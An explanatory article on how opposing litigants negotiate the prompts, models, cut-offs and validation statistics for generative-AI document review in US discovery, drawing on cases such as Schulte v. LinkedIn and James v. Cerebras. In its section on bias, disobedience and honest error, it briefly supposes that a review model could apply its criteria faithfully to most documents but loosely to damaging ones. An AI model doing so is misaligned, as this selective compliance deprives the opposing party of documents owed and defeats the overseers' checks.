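# How opposing parties can agree on the instructions of one shared AI system

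## Why opponents end up relying on one AI

In the discovery stage of a US lawsuit, each side must give the other the documents relevant to the dispute, including those that hurt its own case. Suppose a manufacturer is accused of fixing prices with a rival. It has a million emails, and the plaintiffs have a right to every one that concerns the alleged deal. A language model follows a page or two of written instructions to decide which emails the plaintiffs receive, and they never see the rest. Both sides now depend on the same model and the same instructions, but they want opposite results.

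People could read the documents themselves, but it would take them much longer. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave LLP compared two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid litigation. *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron's commentary on the study, reports that 24 people spent 1,123 hours on the conventional review, while the AI review took 18 hours of one lawyer's time. At the pace of the conventional review, a million emails would take 25,000 hours or more.

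In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust class action in California, LinkedIn told the plaintiffs in spring 2026 that the AI tool Relativity aiR would make the final decisions on a pool of 204,444 documents, with people checking samples. The plaintiffs contested the search terms that had narrowed the pool and asked for error figures, but they never objected to a machine making those decisions, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*. Andrew Peck, the retired judge who in 2012 gave the first judicial approval to computer-assisted review, and his colleague Reema Holz describe the resulting order as the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that role.

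The holder is the party whose documents, systems or facilities are examined, here the manufacturer. The seeker is the party that relies on the result, here the plaintiffs. The operator is whoever runs the AI. In litigation the operator is usually the holder, acting through its lawyers and their software supplier, but it could be a neutral third party.

An audit has the same roles, arranged differently. The company holds the ledgers and contracts and wants a clean report, while the auditor seeks an answer that investors or a regulator will rely on. If the auditor uses its own AI to go through the records, it is both the seeker and the operator. The company then worries about how much the auditor will learn about its business, and the auditor worries that the company has learned what the AI looks for and prepared the records accordingly.

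In treaty verification, the holder is a state, such as one that has promised to dismantle warheads, and the seekers are the other side's inspectors. The inspectors want to confirm that the object in the container is a real warhead, but the state cannot let them learn how it works. Neither side trusts equipment that the other brought, so arms controllers have worked on information barriers, which measure something secret and show only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. An AI that read one state's secrets on behalf of another would likewise need both states' trust and would have to reveal only what they had agreed.

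### How a model reviews one document

One of the manufacturer's million emails reads, "Spoke to Dan. They'll hold at 40 if we do." The question is whether this email is responsive, meaning that the seeker has a right to receive it.

Before the run, the operator's lawyers write a prompt, which can be up to 15,000 characters long in Relativity aiR, the tool used in both the LinkedIn case and the Redgrave study. Relativity's *Developing prompt criteria* lists what the prompt should contain: an overview of the case, a list of people and their aliases, jargon and code names that an outsider wouldn't understand, and the criteria for relevance, ideally in five to ten sentences. The software sends the prompt and the text of the email to the model. The model returns a predicted label, a score and a rationale, with passages from the email that support them and a short counterargument listing assumptions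 or further facts that could reverse the prediction. Relativity's *Analyzing aiR Review results* explains that scores run from 0 to 4, where 2 means borderline and 3 means relevant. A document that the software could not analyse properly gets −1.

If the prompt identifies Dan as the rival's head of sales, the email probably earns a 3 or a 4. Without that line, the email is only about somebody holding at 40 of something, and a 1 would be defensible.

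The score has no effect until somebody sets a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from 3 to 2 sends every borderline document to the seeker instead of leaving it with the holder. Relativity also warns that scores may shift between adjacent levels when the same prompt runs twice on the same document, so an email near the cut-off can fall on either side by chance. According to Relativity's *aiR for Review*, the model learns nothing from one email that it could apply to the next.

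In technology-assisted review (TAR), the older method, lawyers label a set of documents and the software learns from those labels to rank or sort the rest. In the usual workflow, according to *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026), a lawyer still makes the decision on each document that the software brings up. Generative AI review needs no training examples, because its criteria are written in a text that two opponents can read and argue over. The court in *Schulte* nevertheless called aiR "a form of technology-assisted review". DLA Piper (2026), the law firm where Peck and Holz work, takes this as a signal that generative tools may count as the next stage of a technology that courts already accept.

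### What joint instructions have to fix

Joint instructions are everything that the parties settle about the AI's task, and the prompt is the part that people think of. A full set covers six things:

- the data, meaning whose files and which dates, and any search terms that thin out the pile beforehand (LinkedIn used 25 search strings, and a document that matched none of them never reached the model);
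- the exclusions, such as images, videos and spreadsheets full of formulas, for which Relativity's prompt guide advises against using the tool, and a decision on who reads them instead;
- the model and its version;
- the prompt;
- the threshold, including what happens to documents that return an error;
- the form of the output, which may be a bare yes or no, or may include the scores and reasons.

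The order that the two sides negotiated in *James v. Cerebras Systems* in July 2026 includes most of these. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) summarises the order.

Two parties could agree on every word of the prompt and still disagree about the result. Relativity adds its own instructions to the user's prompt and regularly revises them. It tells customers that outputs may differ after an update even if the prompt criteria stay the same. Its AI products use at least five models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. The choice of model matters in general, though it is hard to say how much it matters in a given lawsuit. *When LLMs Disagree* (2025) used the same prompt to have two open models, LLaMA and Qwen, filter documents for relevance, and treated their disagreements as evidence that each model has its own filtering tendencies.

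The threshold for counting a document as responsive can affect the results as much as the choice of model. Cormack and Grossman (2026) reexamined the Redgrave data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* and found two workable settings for aiR. The strict one counted only documents that the tool rated responsive or highly responsive. The liberal one added marginal documents and those that had returned an error. The study's headline result, that the AI found 88% of the responsive documents, depended on the liberal setting. An agreement that did not specify how to treat errors would have left that choice to the operator.

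### Complete for one side, closed to the other

The seeker wants proof that nothing was left out, while the holder wants to reveal nothing beyond what it owes. *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* (2022), a theoretical paper from Northwestern University, formalizes these aims as requirements that the seeker receive all responsive documents and as few non-responsive ones as possible. The manufacturer could meet the first requirement by handing over all million emails, or the second by handing over none. The two conflict because the obvious way for the plaintiffs to check that the withheld emails are irrelevant is to read them, and those emails contain product plans, personnel files and private correspondence that the plaintiffs have no claim to.

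If the manufacturer alone instructs the AI, its lawyers must turn the plaintiffs' formal request for documents into a prompt. Relativity's guide sensibly advises them to summarise the request instead of pasting it in, since requests tend to be too long and complex to give good results. But somebody on the manufacturer's side then chooses which parts of the request to keep, and small choices can matter. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) cites benchmarking studies in which AI judgments of relevance varied with the prompting strategy. The plaintiffs cannot measure what went missing because, as ComplexDiscovery points out, only the party holding the documents has the data to do so. The manufacturer is also paying its lawyers for work that helps its adversary.

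The manufacturer would have equally good reasons to refuse if the plaintiffs controlled the AI. The AI would have access to everything, and the plaintiffs' lawyers might learn facts that no request covered. A confidentiality order and professional duties reduce that risk, but the manufacturer has to trust the lawyers to comply. The plaintiffs also have every reason to write a broad prompt, since extra documents are little burden to them and might help with another claim. Even if they wanted to write a good prompt, they would be poorly placed to do so. In the Northwestern paper's model, the party seeking documents can recognise a responsive one on sight but cannot specify a classifier in advance without real documents, which only the other party has. Language models weaken this objection because they can work from a specification in plain English, but the plaintiffs may still not know what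 to specify, since they may never have heard of Dan.

A neutral operator would keep the files out of the plaintiffs' hands, but somebody still has to write its instructions. These suspicions are older than generative AI. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) describes the same dispute over TAR. Critics called TAR opaque, open to abuse and favourable to litigants who use it often, while defence lawyers complained that plaintiffs used demands for transparency to drive up costs and extract confidential information.

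### Counting what a review found and missed

Arguments about completeness need numbers, and four terms carry most of them. In the Redgrave study an expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the AI's answers and judged 73 of them responsive. The percentages that Cormack and Grossman report for aiR at its liberal setting imply these counts:

| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
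|---|---|---|---|
| AI marked responsive | 64 | 160 | 224 |
| AI marked not responsive (null set) | 9 | 767 | 776 |
| Total | 73 | 927 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review found, here 64 of 73, or 88%. Precision is the share of documents marked responsive that actually are, here 64 of 224, or 29%. The null set is the set of documents that the AI marked as not responsive and that the holder would therefore keep, here 776. The elusion rate is the share of the null set that is responsive, here 9 of 776, or about 1.2%.

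The seeker cares most about recall, and the holder has reason to care about precision. At the same rates, a review of the manufacturer's million emails would give the plaintiffs 160,000 they had no right to and withhold 9,000 they should have received. Relativity's *Review validation statistics* notes that a higher threshold generally raises precision and lowers recall, so moving the threshold mostly shifts the harm from one side to the other.

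A low elusion rate can make a review look more complete than it is. This review missed one responsive document in eight, but its elusion rate was only 1.2%, largely because responsive documents were rare. A review that marked nothing as responsive would have had an elusion rate of only 7.3% on this sample.

All four figures also treat one expert's judgment as correct. In the same study, the contract lawyers who did the first-pass human review rejected 34% of the documents the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents they accepted. Cormack and Grossman consider this much disagreement normal among professional reviewers and don't take it as a sign that either side was unreasonable. Opponents in a lawsuit therefore need to agree whose judgment counts before "88% recall" has a settled meaning.

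### Bias, disobedience and honest error

Suppose the email about Dan never reaches the plaintiffs. They cannot see why, and there are three quite different possible causes.

The instructions may have been biased. Perhaps the prompt left Dan off the list of people, or covered only "agreements" on price, so that a phone call did not qualify. Testing the model's output against the prompt would find nothing wrong, because the model followed the prompt exactly. The fault is that the prompt does not match the original request. Guha and colleagues describe the equivalent in TAR, where the software may never learn to flag emails from a particular mailing list if lawyers leave that list's emails out of the training examples.

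Alternatively, the instructions might have been fair but not followed. The operator might have used an earlier draft of the prompt or skipped one manager's mailbox. Guha and colleagues also consider a lawyer who alters a document so that the software misjudges it. The model itself could apply the criteria carefully to most emails but loosely to the damaging ones. Departures that occur only where they suit one side are selective compliance, whether the operator or the model is responsible. A departure can also occur without bad faith. For example, if the vendor updates the system halfway through the review, the system that finishes the job may not be the one the parties agreed on.

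Finally, fair instructions and a faithful run can still produce a wrong answer. The human team in the Redgrave study had nobody to deceive, yet its standard quality check indicated that it had found 100% of the responsive documents. A random sample of the whole population put the figure at 64%. Cameron attributes the gap to documents that reviewers wrongly rejected, which dropped out of the production and went back into the software as training examples, where the check could not detect the mistakes. The expert was fallible too. After reading the AI's reasoning on 151 close calls, he reversed himself on ten documents he had marked not responsive and moved six more to borderline. No second expert reviewed those changes, so nobody knows whether the AI corrected his mistakes or persuaded him to change correct answers.

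## What a negotiated protocol contains

Opposing parties in lawsuits negotiated how to train document-review software more than a decade before they negotiated prompts. They usually did so in an ESI (electronically stored information) protocol, an agreement on how each side will search, review and hand over its electronic records. Once a judge signs the protocol, it becomes a court order, and a party that breaks it risks sanctions.

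### Training the software together

*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis* was a discrimination suit that five women brought against an advertising group and its public relations subsidiary, MSL. MSL held about three million emails and wanted to sort them with technology-assisted review (TAR), which lawyers then called predictive coding. The plaintiffs accepted the technology but distrusted MSL's plan for training it. Judge Andrew Peck warned MSL early that it would have to show the plaintiffs its seed set, the labelled examples from which the software learns, including those MSL had marked irrelevant. Without the irrelevant examples, the plaintiffs could not tell whether MSL was teaching the software to discard relevant emails.

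MSL's senior lawyers did nearly all of the labelling, as Peck recounts in *Opinion and Order* (2012). They started with a random sample of 2,399 emails, then added documents they had picked by judgment and the top fifty hits from various keyword searches. MSL also labelled about 4,000 more documents found with keywords the plaintiffs supplied. The parties agreed on two extra issue tags after MSL had finished the random sample, so MSL offered to let the plaintiffs apply those tags and to feed their labels into the system.

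Training would then run for seven rounds. In each, MSL would check at least 500 documents to see whether the software was still finding new relevant ones. Afterwards MSL would read a random sample of 2,399 discarded documents. At every stage the plaintiffs would see each document MSL had looked at, unless it was privileged, which mostly means a confidential exchange between client and lawyer. If the plaintiffs disagreed with a label in the seed set, the lawyers for both sides would try to resolve the dispute before going to Peck. Peck was prepared to order more rounds, "five or 500 or whatever it takes", if the software still seemed unstable after seven.

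This protocol was only loosely joint. Peck had largely rejected the plaintiffs' draft, and they signed the final text while recording an objection to all of it. A district judge upheld the protocol that April, according to eDiscovery Law's *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*.

One of the plaintiffs' better complaints was that the protocol did not set in advance how many relevant documents the final sample of discards could contain before the review counted as a failure. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (2012), a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, Peck replied that it was too early to pick a number, because one highly damaging email among the discards might mean retraining the software, while several that repeated known facts might not matter. He had also been unwilling to let MSL stop after the 40,000 top-ranked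 documents, whose review would cost $200,000, before anyone knew what the lower-ranked documents contained.

In the same year, experts from both sides of *In re Actos*, a group of product-liability suits over a diabetes drug, reviewed and labelled the seed set simultaneously, according to Peck's later ruling in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, *Opinion & Order* (2015). The seeker could therefore apply its own view of relevance when the examples were labelled, whereas the *Da Silva Moore* plaintiffs mostly had to object to labels that MSL had already chosen. In both cases the holder gave up some privacy, because its opponents read irrelevant documents that they had no claim to. MSL had volunteered to show them these documents, and in 2015 Peck still considered it an open question how much a party had to reveal about its seed set.

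A government agency can insist on more. When the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division investigates a merger, the companies want clearance and have limited room to negotiate how they review their files. Guha and colleagues summarise the Division's model agreement on predictive coding. Companies may use the software only on text, and they may not first use other analytics to reduce the set of documents. Foreign-language documents need their own workflow, with separate seed sets and training rounds, presumably because software trained on English examples has learnt little about Japanese ones.

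That summary dates from 2022 and covers only predictive coding. The ban on thinning would carry over easily to generative AI, but the language rule would need rewriting because a model that follows written instructions has no seed set or training rounds to separate.

### From a promise to talk to a detailed order

Generative AI first appeared in these agreements as a topic for later discussion. In February 2025 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and Tesla, which it was suing, filed a proposed *Second Stipulated Order* (2025) with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If either side wants generative AI to replace lawyers' decisions on responsiveness, the two must confer about the process and about a statistically sound way to measure recall. The party using the tool must disclose enough to make those talks meaningful. The order leaves the model, the prompt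 and the threshold to be negotiated. It also says that a party cannot withhold a document it knows is responsive on the grounds that the search failed to find it.

The protocol in *James v. Cerebras Systems*, a case in the same court, settles far more in advance. The plaintiffs are authors who allege that Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, trained its own language models on pirated books. Darius James has since dropped out, but two other authors remain, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *James v. Cerebras Systems*. The parties negotiated the protocol from a model order that the district introduced in 2015, and had to explain every change they made. Magistrate Judge Robert Illman signed the protocol in early July 2026.

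In *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, Kelly Twigger, a discovery lawyer who runs the legal research company Minerva26, describes an agreed protocol that gives generative AI review its own rules. Twigger had not seen one before. The protocol has separate provisions for search terms, technology-assisted review (TAR) and "AI responsiveness review". The last category covers language models, clustering, similarity analysis and several other techniques whenever a party uses them to decide whether to produce, withhold or redact a document. This definition is broad enough that a party can't avoid the rules by renaming its tool. A party that chooses AI review must tell the other side and provide a written plan containing everything listed in the protocol's Appendix 4.

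### The model and the documents it reads

The plan must identify each model, its version and where it runs. This makes it harder for the operator to discuss one system with the plaintiffs and use another. But the holder can disclose only what it knows, and the vendor may change the system during the review. Twigger asks whether a party must document every update to a tool that seems to relaunch almost daily, and thinks the answer is probably yes. A relaunch doesn't necessarily bring a new model, but the worry is reasonable because the model's name and version would not reveal, for example, a change in the instructions that a vendor adds to its customers' prompts.

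The party using AI must also state that its system is "generally accepted within the e-discovery industry as a reasonably reliable tool". This should discourage the use of untested products, but the phrase has no settled meaning. Twigger asks who decides what is generally accepted when a tool may be six months old. Even for TAR, which has a much longer record, Grossman's *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* describes certification of tools and protocols by a recognised body as something for "a perfect world". *Guardrails Before Greenlights*, an outlook for 2026 from the law firm Winston & Strawn, calls the use of generative AI for production decisions "largely uncharted territury". The *Cerebras* parties agreed to the phrase and are unlikely to fight over it, but others who copy it may have to. Even a well-regarded tool would not protect a plaintiff whose opponent had written a bad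 prompt.

The holder must also explain how it chose the documents that the AI reads, including any earlier cuts by search term, date, person or duplicate detection. It must list the file types that it kept from the AI, such as images or badly scanned pages, and say how it reviewed them instead. If people read them, the plaintiffs can ask for the readers' credentials. These terms cover documents removed before the AI could read them, which no examination of its answers could reveal.

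A separate section covers layering, where a document has to pass two filters, such as search terms and then AI. Each filter can discard responsive documents that the other would have kept. According to Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026), the parties agreed that the holder must announce that it intends to layer, discuss the plan, compare the number of hits with and without layering, and let the seeker sample what the filters excluded. The plaintiffs in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* had no such agreement and failed to get a judge to prohibit layering. The *Cerebras* terms still allow layering, however, and a plaintiff who finds the sample alarming would have to persuade the other side or the judge to change the process.

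### Prompts, scores and human checks

The provision on prompts, which surprised other lawyers, requires a party using AI to hand over all its prompts, templates, instruction sets and parameter settings. If the party later changes a prompt, it must send a redline, a copy with the edits marked, within three business days. It must also report how often it adjusted the prompts or the model during the review and how the results changed.

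Suppose the price-fixing manufacturer's first prompt covers "any contact with competitors about prices" and its third covers only "agreements with competitors on prices". Under these terms, the plaintiffs would see the narrower wording and could ask how many documents it had excluded. If the prompts were private, the plaintiffs would probably never learn that the wording had changed.

But the plaintiffs won't catch every problem by reading the prompt. If the list of people omits Dan, plaintiffs who have never heard of him have no reason to notice. Three business days may also be long enough for a fast system to review much of the collection under the new wording. In Twigger's account, the plaintiffs have a right to see the prompts but cannot veto them.

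The holder must explain how the system produces its scores and where the cut-offs lie. It must also report the distribution of scores from the initial run and the number of documents in each category. If 900 documents reached the cut-off and 60,000 fell just below it, the plaintiffs would have a concrete reason to ask for a sample of the 60,000. This could matter a great deal in front of a judge, since the *Schulte* plaintiffs lost partly because they had nothing more specific than a total. However, the required distribution comes from the initial run, and a new prompt could change the scores.

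People must confirm the AI's decisions on privilege, because a mistake can hurt either side. If the AI wrongly marks a document as privileged, the plaintiffs never receive it, and if it wrongly clears one, they receive the defendant's legal advice. In case reviewers miss a mistake, the protocol also provides that producing a privileged document does not waive the privilege.

Decisions on responsiveness get looser supervision. The holder must check for hallucination (invented content), oversummarisation and misclassification, test how the prompts perform, and report how many documents people read. Twigger's account includes no minimum number of documents and no pass mark for the checks, so two parties could comply while doing very different amounts of work. Under the protocol, the lawyers remain responsible for whatever they produce and can't blame the model if a production is incomplete.

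### Testing the result and keeping records

Once the AI has finished, the holder must sample enough of the null set to give a margin of error of plus or minus two percentage points at 95% confidence. The holder reports recall, precision, the elusion rate and richness (the share of all documents that are responsive). Exterro's *When AI and Hyperlinks Meet Discovery* quotes the order as stating that elusion "shall not exceed 3%". If it does, the parties must meet and take corrective measures, which in practice means another negotiation. They did not settle beforehand whether the remedy would be a new prompt, a lower cut-off or people rereading the null set.

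Twigger finds the two-point margin tight because many TAR reviews have used five points, but MSL designed its 2,399-document samples to the same precision in 2012. The 3% limit departs further from earlier practice. It is close to what the *Da Silva Moore* plaintiffs wanted and Peck declined to set in advance. Peck's reason for declining still holds, because an email that would decide the case counts the same towards the 3% as one that repeats what everybody knows.

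The 2012 plaintiffs were also going to see every unprivileged document in MSL's final sample. The *Cerebras* parties may not have the same access, since Twigger describes a duty to report rates. Those rates depend on which sampled documents are judged responsive, and the holder's own reviewers will normally make that judgment. If their interpretation of the request is as narrow as the prompt's, they will report a low elusion rate however many responsive documents were missed.

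Bulk documents can also distort the figures. Guha and colleagues report that in the antitrust suit *Epic v. Apple*, 2.2 million of the roughly 3.8 million documents Apple had produced were versions of one automatic email about iTunes content. Epic calculated that Apple could show overall recall above 75% while finding only 57% of the other responsive documents. The companies' final validation protocol excluded any document that made up more than 2% of the collection.

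In *Cerebras*, a party that uses AI must keep records of its settings and a log of every version of its prompts. The plaintiffs would need these to establish whether the prompt they had seen was the one that ran. In another case, in December 2026, a district judge held that an expert's opinions were based partly on the prompts the expert's team had used to choose which documents the expert would read. But no complete record of those prompts existed, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). The *Cerebras* log should prevent such a gap, although the party under suspicion keeps the log.

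A party may withhold a prompt from disclosure only if it is proprietary, and must still record that the prompt exists and let the other side's lawyers inspect it. This protects a vendor's trade secrets while still allowing the other side to check the instructions. However, the lawyers are not allowed to show the prompt to their clients, who in many disputes are the people most likely to notice that it omits a product or a colleague. The parties could also disagree about which prompts are proprietary.

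All AI processing must take place inside the secure system that stores the documents, unless the parties agree otherwise in writing. A companion order governs how each side may use AI on the other's protected material. The AI tool's supplier must not train on the documents and must meet industry security standards. The parties recorded that their business accounts with ChatGPT and Harvey, a legal AI product, qualify. Twigger worries that these rules give each side a new reason to mark too many of its documents as protected, since marking them restricts which tools its opponent can use on them. The order forbids indiscriminate marking, but the opponent will probably have to notice it and complain.

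### Arguing over the prompt

Lawyers have acted out the dispute over prompts in a mock negotiation on stage, including at Relativity Fest, a conference hosted by the vendor Relativity. Relativity turned the negotiation into an illustrated story. In the story, a honey company faces a class action and a Justice Department investigation for allegedly selling products that contained THC, the intoxicating compound in cannabis, without a proper label. The company wants to review its documents with generative AI.

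The government's lawyers ask for the validation figures, and the company hesitantly agrees. The plaintiffs' lawyer then asks for the prompt criteria, arguing that poor instructions will produce poor results. The company's lawyers refuse. They argue that the prompt, like the guidance a law firm writes for human reviewers, contains a lawyer's interpretation of the case and is therefore work product, which US law lets a lawyer keep from the adversary. The opposing argument is that a prompt is closer to a list of search terms, which parties often exchange to agree on what they are looking for.

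Each comparison seems right about part of the prompt. The criteria for relevance work like search terms, and a plaintiff probably could not assess the review without them. The overview of the case and the list of people are more like a lawyer's notes. If the manufacturer's prompt explains that Dan is the rival's head of sales, sharing it gives the plaintiffs a lead before they receive any emails. But if the manufacturer leaves that line out, the review could miss the email about Dan, and the plaintiffs would not receive it.

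Someone in the story suggests using the plaintiffs' formal request as the prompt, which would leave little to hide but goes against the advice in Relativity's own guide. In the end, the plaintiffs and the government suggest criteria, the company's lawyers draw on them to write their own prompt, and the company shares its validation metrics.

These terms favour the company because its opponents can suggest wording, but it doesn't promise to show them which suggestions it adopted. The setting also favours the technology. A technical expert assures the doubters that the AI is more accurate than human review, and they soon move on to other questions. The performance is useful for learning which arguments lawyers expect to meet, but it can't show how a judge would respond to them.

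### Why agree to so much, and at what cost

Twigger's first reaction to the *Cerebras* protocol was "I would never agree to any of this". Federal rules do not require a party to hand over its prompts, report validation figures or test for elusion. These terms bind only the parties who agreed to them, so Exterro goes too far when it tells its readers that AI configurations "are now discoverable".

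Twigger guesses that the defence lawyers had learnt from experience. Cerebras's law firm, Keker, Van Nest & Peters, also represents OpenAI in its copyright cases, where Twigger says OpenAI fought over disclosure and mostly lost. Agreeing on the terms at the start may have looked cheaper than arguing about them one motion at a time.

A recent ruling by the same district court gave both sides another reason to negotiate. In March 2025, in *ESI and Deposition Protocol for Andersen v Stability AI* (2025), the court ruled on a similar dispute between artists and AI companies and decided that a detailed protocol, similar to the plaintiffs' proposal, was warranted. The defendants' draft had not addressed validation, and the court found it appropriate for a protocol to do so "meaningfully", as EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific* (2025) reports. Cerebras could therefore expect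 a judge to impose a demanding protocol if it refused to negotiate. The plaintiffs could not count on a favorable ruling on disclosure either. Berman and colleagues describe the TAR decisions on disclosure as split and expect courts to keep reaching different conclusions where no protocol settles the matter.

Reciprocity probably explains less. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* both companies had to search their own files, and Guha and colleagues point out that this gave them symmetric incentives, since each would also bear any burden it imposed on the other. A few authors presumably have far fewer documents than a chip company, so most of the work under the *Cerebras* protocol would fall on Cerebras. But the AI provisions apply only to a party that chooses to use AI, so Cerebras gave up little by agreeing to them if it was unsure whether it would use AI.

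The most common objection is the loss of work product protection. eDiscovery Today was surprised that the parties did not treat their prompts as protected. Twigger cites two recent decisions that protected a litigant's prompts, *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X*, but accepts that the situation was different. Those litigants were using a chatbot to think through their cases, whereas a review prompt determines what the other side receives. Under the *Cerebras* protocol, producing work product in the case does not waive protection elsewhere, but it is less clear that this covers a prompt that a party discloses on purpose.

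Cost is a more practical problem. Tightening the margin of error from five points to two multiplies the validation sample by about six, and lawyers have to read every document in it. Somebody must also keep the logs and send out a redline each time lawyers revise a prompt, which may be many times. Twigger thinks only a well-funded party with sophisticated suppliers could manage this, and expects other lawyers to receive copies of the protocol within a year. A small company that signed one without reading it closely could breach a court order.

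The expense could also push parties away from AI. Twigger describes no equivalent of Appendix 4 for human reviewers, and lawyers have traditionally kept their instructions to them private. A defendant that finds the AI rules too burdensome can go back to human review, which in the Redgrave study missed more of the responsive documents than the AI did at its liberal setting.

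## What each side may see when there is no agreement

When a plaintiff asks for the defendant's prompts, the defendant's lawyers will consider what a judge would order if they refused. If the judge would probably order nothing, the plaintiff has to offer something in exchange or do without. If the judge might order an inspection of the withheld documents, the defendant may prefer to offer a more limited one on its own terms. The expected result of a failed negotiation, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point, therefore influences deals that never come before a judge.

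Negotiators can find such results in court records. In June 2026 the two sides in a group of antitrust suits against Zelis, a healthcare company, and several large insurers sent a federal court in Massachusetts rival protocols for TAR. They disagreed on three points, including how to validate the results. Their lawyers told the court in a *Joint Progress Report* (2026) that the two sides had settled all three by 20 July, three days before a conference with the magistrate judge. The lawyers gave no reason, but the final protocol has a stopping rule much like one that a California court had imposed on Uber two years earlier. The Zelis parties may stop reviewing only when the last few batches, at least 1,000 documents in all, are no more than 10% to 15% responsive. Uber had to continue until consecutive batches of the same total size were at most 10% responsive.

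That earlier ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024), settled many disputes between Uber and passengers who were suing over sexual assaults, and neither side won them all. Uber could use search terms to narrow the set of files before TAR, and it did not have to label a training sample with the plaintiffs, because its software learned continuously and needed no separate training stage. But Uber had to disclose both its recall estimate and the figures behind it. The Sedona Principles, a set of guidelines on electronic discovery, state that the responding party is "best situated" to choose how to search its own files. Holders like to quote that line, but the court declined to write it into the protocol.

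### The figures LinkedIn could keep to itself

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn, the holder of the documents, won every point. According to Minerva26, the parties had negotiated their protocol in 2023 without AI review in mind. Its only relevant requirement was that a party disclose whether it would use TAR to filter out non-responsive documents. On 15 May 2026, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs its 25 search strings and said it would run Relativity aiR on the documents they found. When the plaintiffs asked for more detail eight days later, LinkedIn explained how aiR and its human checkers would divide the work.

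The plaintiffs then asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler to make LinkedIn run aiR on the complete files of all 19 employees whose records it was searching, without applying the strings first. They also asked for elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of people checking the AI. Beeler denied all of these requests on 30 June.

The plaintiffs argued that the strings would "artificially reduce" the pool that aiR read, which is a real danger of layering. But they attacked the practice in general and never showed that these strings were too narrow. According to Berman and colleagues, Beeler wrote that their concern "might be warranted" if they had shown this. Two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, and Beeler thought that processing, hosting and reviewing several terabytes would cost too much for what it might add. An executive at a discovery company, quoted by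 ComplexDiscovery, took the order to mean that cheap machine reading had not changed that calculation, although Beeler weighed only these volumes and this evidence. The order gave the parties 21 days to discuss the strings and left the plaintiffs free to propose specific changes.

Beeler refused the error figures for two independent reasons, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026). LinkedIn had already told the plaintiffs everything the protocol required, and the request was "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side searched for documents instead of into the facts of the case. US courts disfavour such inquiries because they rarely bear on who should win and can easily cost more than they are worth. A party that wants one must point to a specific deficiency in what it received, and "mere speculation" is not enough.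 The plaintiffs pointed only to the size of the pool, which did not satisfy Beeler, according to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026).

The plaintiffs' list did not include the prompt, so *Schulte* leaves open whether a seeker can get it.

Lawyers disagree about how much LinkedIn's openness helped. Peck (2026) suggests in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* that LinkedIn's "proactive disclosure" supported its position. ComplexDiscovery points out that the protocol compelled the first disclosure and that LinkedIn gave the useful details only after the plaintiffs asked. LinkedIn described its process but revealed nothing about how well the process worked.

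A single extra clause in the protocol might have reversed the result on the error figures. Courts do enforce AI terms in their orders, sometimes more strictly than a party expects. On 2 December 2026, in *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a magistrate judge in Kansas held that a defendant without a lawyer had violated a protective order by giving an AI agent access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files. The order required him to first certify certain safeguards in writing. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files had stayed on his own drive, but the judge counted the access as submission (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*).

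### Finding a gap from the outside

The rule against discovery on discovery is awkward for the seeker, who must show that something is missing before getting the holder's figures on what the AI missed.

This is difficult but sometimes possible. ComplexDiscovery suggests that seekers compare a production with other sources, note whose files never appear, and document missing threads. In the price-fixing case, suppose the rival is also a defendant and produces an email from Dan to the manufacturer's sales manager. If the manufacturer's production lacks its own copy, the plaintiffs can show the judge a specific gap. They could also point to a gap if the production contained only six emails written that year by a manager who attended every pricing meeting.

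But one of the manufacturer's employees sent the message "Spoke to Dan. They'll hold at 40 if we do" to another, so no outsider has a copy. Unless somebody quoted it in a later email, nothing in the production would suggest that it existed. The rule therefore works best for omissions that leave a trace elsewhere, such as a skipped mailbox, and badly for internal remarks, where people are most likely to be frank about an illegal deal.

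Search strings are easier to challenge because the plaintiffs can read them. If every string in the manufacturer's list contained the word "price" or "agreement", the plaintiffs could immediately object that people fixing prices tend to avoid both words. Beeler noted that the *Schulte* plaintiffs had raised no concerns when they received the strings. They could not have objected to aiR's decisions in this way, because they had not seen its instructions.

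### Three hundred documents from Uber

Two days after Beeler signed the *Schulte* order, Thomas Hixson, another magistrate judge of the same court, let a party seeking documents see details of the other side's review. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was suing Uber, which was using TAR trained on its own reviewers' labels. Uber had produced about 18,000 documents and said this was a quarter of the total. That implied a total of about 72,000, which the FTC called "shockingly low". Uber replied that its estimate had left out Slack messages and that the total would probably be about 156,000.

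The FTC's evidence, like the *Schulte* plaintiffs', was thus mostly a number. The two sides disputed why Uber's reviewers had marked only about 10% of documents as responsive. Uber said the search terms were broad, while the FTC suspected that the reviewers read the requests too narrowly. Hixson wrote that there was "no real way to answer that question without data", according to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026). Hixson therefore ordered some evidence to be produced, whereas Beeler had treated the lack of evidence as a reason to refuse.

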